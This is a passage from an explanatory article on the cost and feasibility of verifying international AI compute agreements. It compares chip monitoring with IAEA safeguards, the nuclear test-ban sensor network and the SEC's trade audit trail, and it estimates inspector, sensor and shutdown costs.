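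Computing is also much more widely used than fissile material, as Cankaya and colleagues note. Few businesses need enriched uranium, but hospitals, banks and film studios may all rent AI chips. A verifier would therefore have to permit almost all uses of computing and look for the few that are prohibited.

The IAEA, too, has had more difficulty with undeclared sites than with declared ones. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared facilities, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA's members approved a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country has to accept it separately. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. It can also lose access it already had. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras, and a larger budget would not have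 restored them.

### A network built before its treaty took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. Its monitoring network is designed to have 337 facilities, which detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, and very low-pitched sound and radioactive particles in the air. By the mid-2020s, almost three decades later, about nine-tenths of them were finished and certified. The network cost around $1 billion to build, or about $3 million per facility, and the organisation that runs it has a budget of roughly $130 million a year.

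Much of the delay arose because many stations are on remote islands, in deserts or in Antarctica, and because the organisation needed the cooperation of each host country. A large AI site already has reliable power, fast network connections, cameras and technicians on duty. Its chips contain counters, and its operator measures its power use closely. Installing a monitor there should be quicker than building a station on an island in the Southern Ocean, provided the operator gives the installers access.

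The network was also useful before it was complete. It detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, when many stations were still missing. An AI monitoring system could likewise begin with the largest sites, but a missing site would matter more. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so other stations can make up for a gap. A power meter measures only the data centre where it is installed, so meters at other sites could not make up for a missing one.

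The treaty still hasn't taken effect, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't done so. Governments can therefore use data from the sensors they paid for, but they can't demand the on-site inspections that the treaty provides for.

### Recording every trade in America

The third precedent, the Consolidated Audit Trail, is closest to AI monitoring in the amount of data it handles. In May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators needed months to explain why because the records were scattered among many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required the industry to build a single database to track each order from beginning to end.

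The SEC did not approve a detailed plan until 2016. The industry then missed the November 2017 deadline for the first reports and replaced the contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting in 2020, eight years after the SEC's order, even though the SEC had legal power over every company involved and the project did not require inventing a new sensor.

The database was planned for about 58 billion records a day, but by the mid-2020s it was taking in several hundred billion. In 2016 the SEC estimated that operating it would cost $36.5 million to $55 million a year. Annual budgets later reached about $250 million, 4.5 to 7 times the estimate.

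Regulators then cut the system back. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. In July a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's arrangement for dividing the cost between exchanges and brokers. The cost in dispute was small for an industry that trades hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of shares a day.

AI activity is growing faster than share trading did, so estimates of an AI monitoring system's cost could be just as wrong. But the gateway device would avoid much of the expense, because the verifier would receive only hashes. With one hash per hundred tokens, a data centre that produces 200 million tokens a second would send about 170 billion hashes a day, nearly three times the number of records the audit trail was planned for. But those hashes would take up only about 5.5 terabytes, and nobody would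 need to match them with records from other companies.

The privacy problem does apply to AI monitoring. The audit trail no longer includes customers' names because critics feared what a thief or the government could do with them. A central store of conversations with AI systems would reveal far more, which is another reason to leave the text with the operator.

### Compared with the cost of data centres

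At $30,000 each, the chips for a data centre with 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion. That is three times what the entire test-ban network cost to build, and equal to well over a decade of the IAEA's safeguards budget. All 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion at the same price.

An AI monitoring system would need more people per site than the IAEA has, partly to supervise repairs. If a site with 100,000 chips had five inspectors on duty at all times, it would need about 25 in total, because each post takes about five people to fill around the clock. At $250,000 a year each, including travel and support, they would cost $6.25 million a year. Staffing all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database this way would cost about $620 million a year.

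A sensor for every chip would cost $10 billion over five years, bringing the total to $2.6 billion a year. The largest technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and related equipment. Even if they spent only $200 billion, monitoring would add 1.3% to their costs. If monitoring cost five times as much as planned, as the audit trail roughly did, it would add 6.5%. Companies would complain about an increase of that size, but it wouldn't stop them from building data centres.

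Some items cost much less. Ansari cites an estimate that the few dozen servers needed to check chips' locations by timing their responses would cost under $1 million over several years. The estimate excludes the staff who would have to investigate thousands of chips that failed to respond.

The total depends heavily on how small a site the agreement covers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that enforcement gets more expensive as the limit falls, because more people have enough chips to break the rules. If every site held exactly the minimum number of chips, 20.2 million chips would fill this many sites:

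| Smallest site covered | Most sites possible | Inspectors' cost at $6.25 million per site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 202 | $1.3 billion a year |
| 10,000 chips | 2,020 | $13 billion a year |
| 1,000 chips | 20,200 | $126 billion a year |

The last two rows overstate the cost, since a small site wouldn't need 25 inspectors. But 20,200 sites would still be about 15 times as many as the IAEA covers. Moving chips into fewer, larger buildings would limit the number of sites, and companies could still own and rent out chips in a shared building. The move would be expensive, though, and governments might hesitate to put so much of their computing power in a few places that an enemy could bomb.

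### Is money the main obstacle?

Cost is a serious obstacle to replacing old chips quickly. Replacing them all at $30,000 each would cost as much as buying the world's present stock again, so governments would almost certainly attach devices to old chips or wait for them to wear out. Cost is also an obstacle if an agreement has to cover very small sites.

The research stage needs very little money, but someone still has to provide it. A company has little reason to pay for a device that would let a foreign government check its work, though it might have more reason if monitoring opened new markets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that reliable checks on how customers use exported chips could replace some outright export bans, which would let American companies sell more chips.

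For the large sites, time and access are bigger problems than money. Doubling the budget might let engineers test several designs at once, but factories would still need years to turn a new chip design into millions of chips. Scher and Thiergart mention that switching chips off until somebody can monitor them would avoid this wait in an emergency. Inspectors need no new technology to confirm that a chip is drawing no power. But if each chip earns $2 an hour, switching off all 20.2 million would cost nearly $1 billion a day. A month of that might be bearable in a crisis, but two years would cost about $700 billion, which is more than it would cost to replace every chip.

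Scher and Thiergart argue that access for inspectors can also substitute for technology. The least intrusive methods, such as chips that report on themselves, take longest to develop, so a government that refuses to admit foreign inspectors may have to wait until the 2030s for an alternative. It may find the alternative just as unwelcome, because some designs would let an outside authority slow down or disable a chip remotely. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving that power to the few countries that produce them. The IAEA can report a reactor's owner to the United Nations, but it can't switch the reactor off. An agreement limited to monitoring would be easier to accept than one that included remote control.

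Koopmanschap and Barten think existing proposals are technically sufficient to control chips at monitored sites and to track new ones, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. But they deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty issues, the problems that have held back the test-ban treaty for thirty years.

Rivals can begin inspections quickly once they agree to them. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning a whole class of nuclear missiles, and they began inspecting each other's sites the following July. The inspectors mostly needed to count and measure missiles, much as the first AI inspectors would count chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a severe scare could produce similar cooperation on AI, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis as a shock that brought rivals together.

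A scare might come at a bad time for the technology. Ansari warns that chip-making may not stay concentrated in a few companies much longer than it takes to develop secure chips. If China or others build their own supply chains first, a treaty would need the consent of more manufacturers, and inspectors would have more factories to watch. Governments can't control when a political agreement becomes possible, but for a few million dollars they could have tested devices ready by then.
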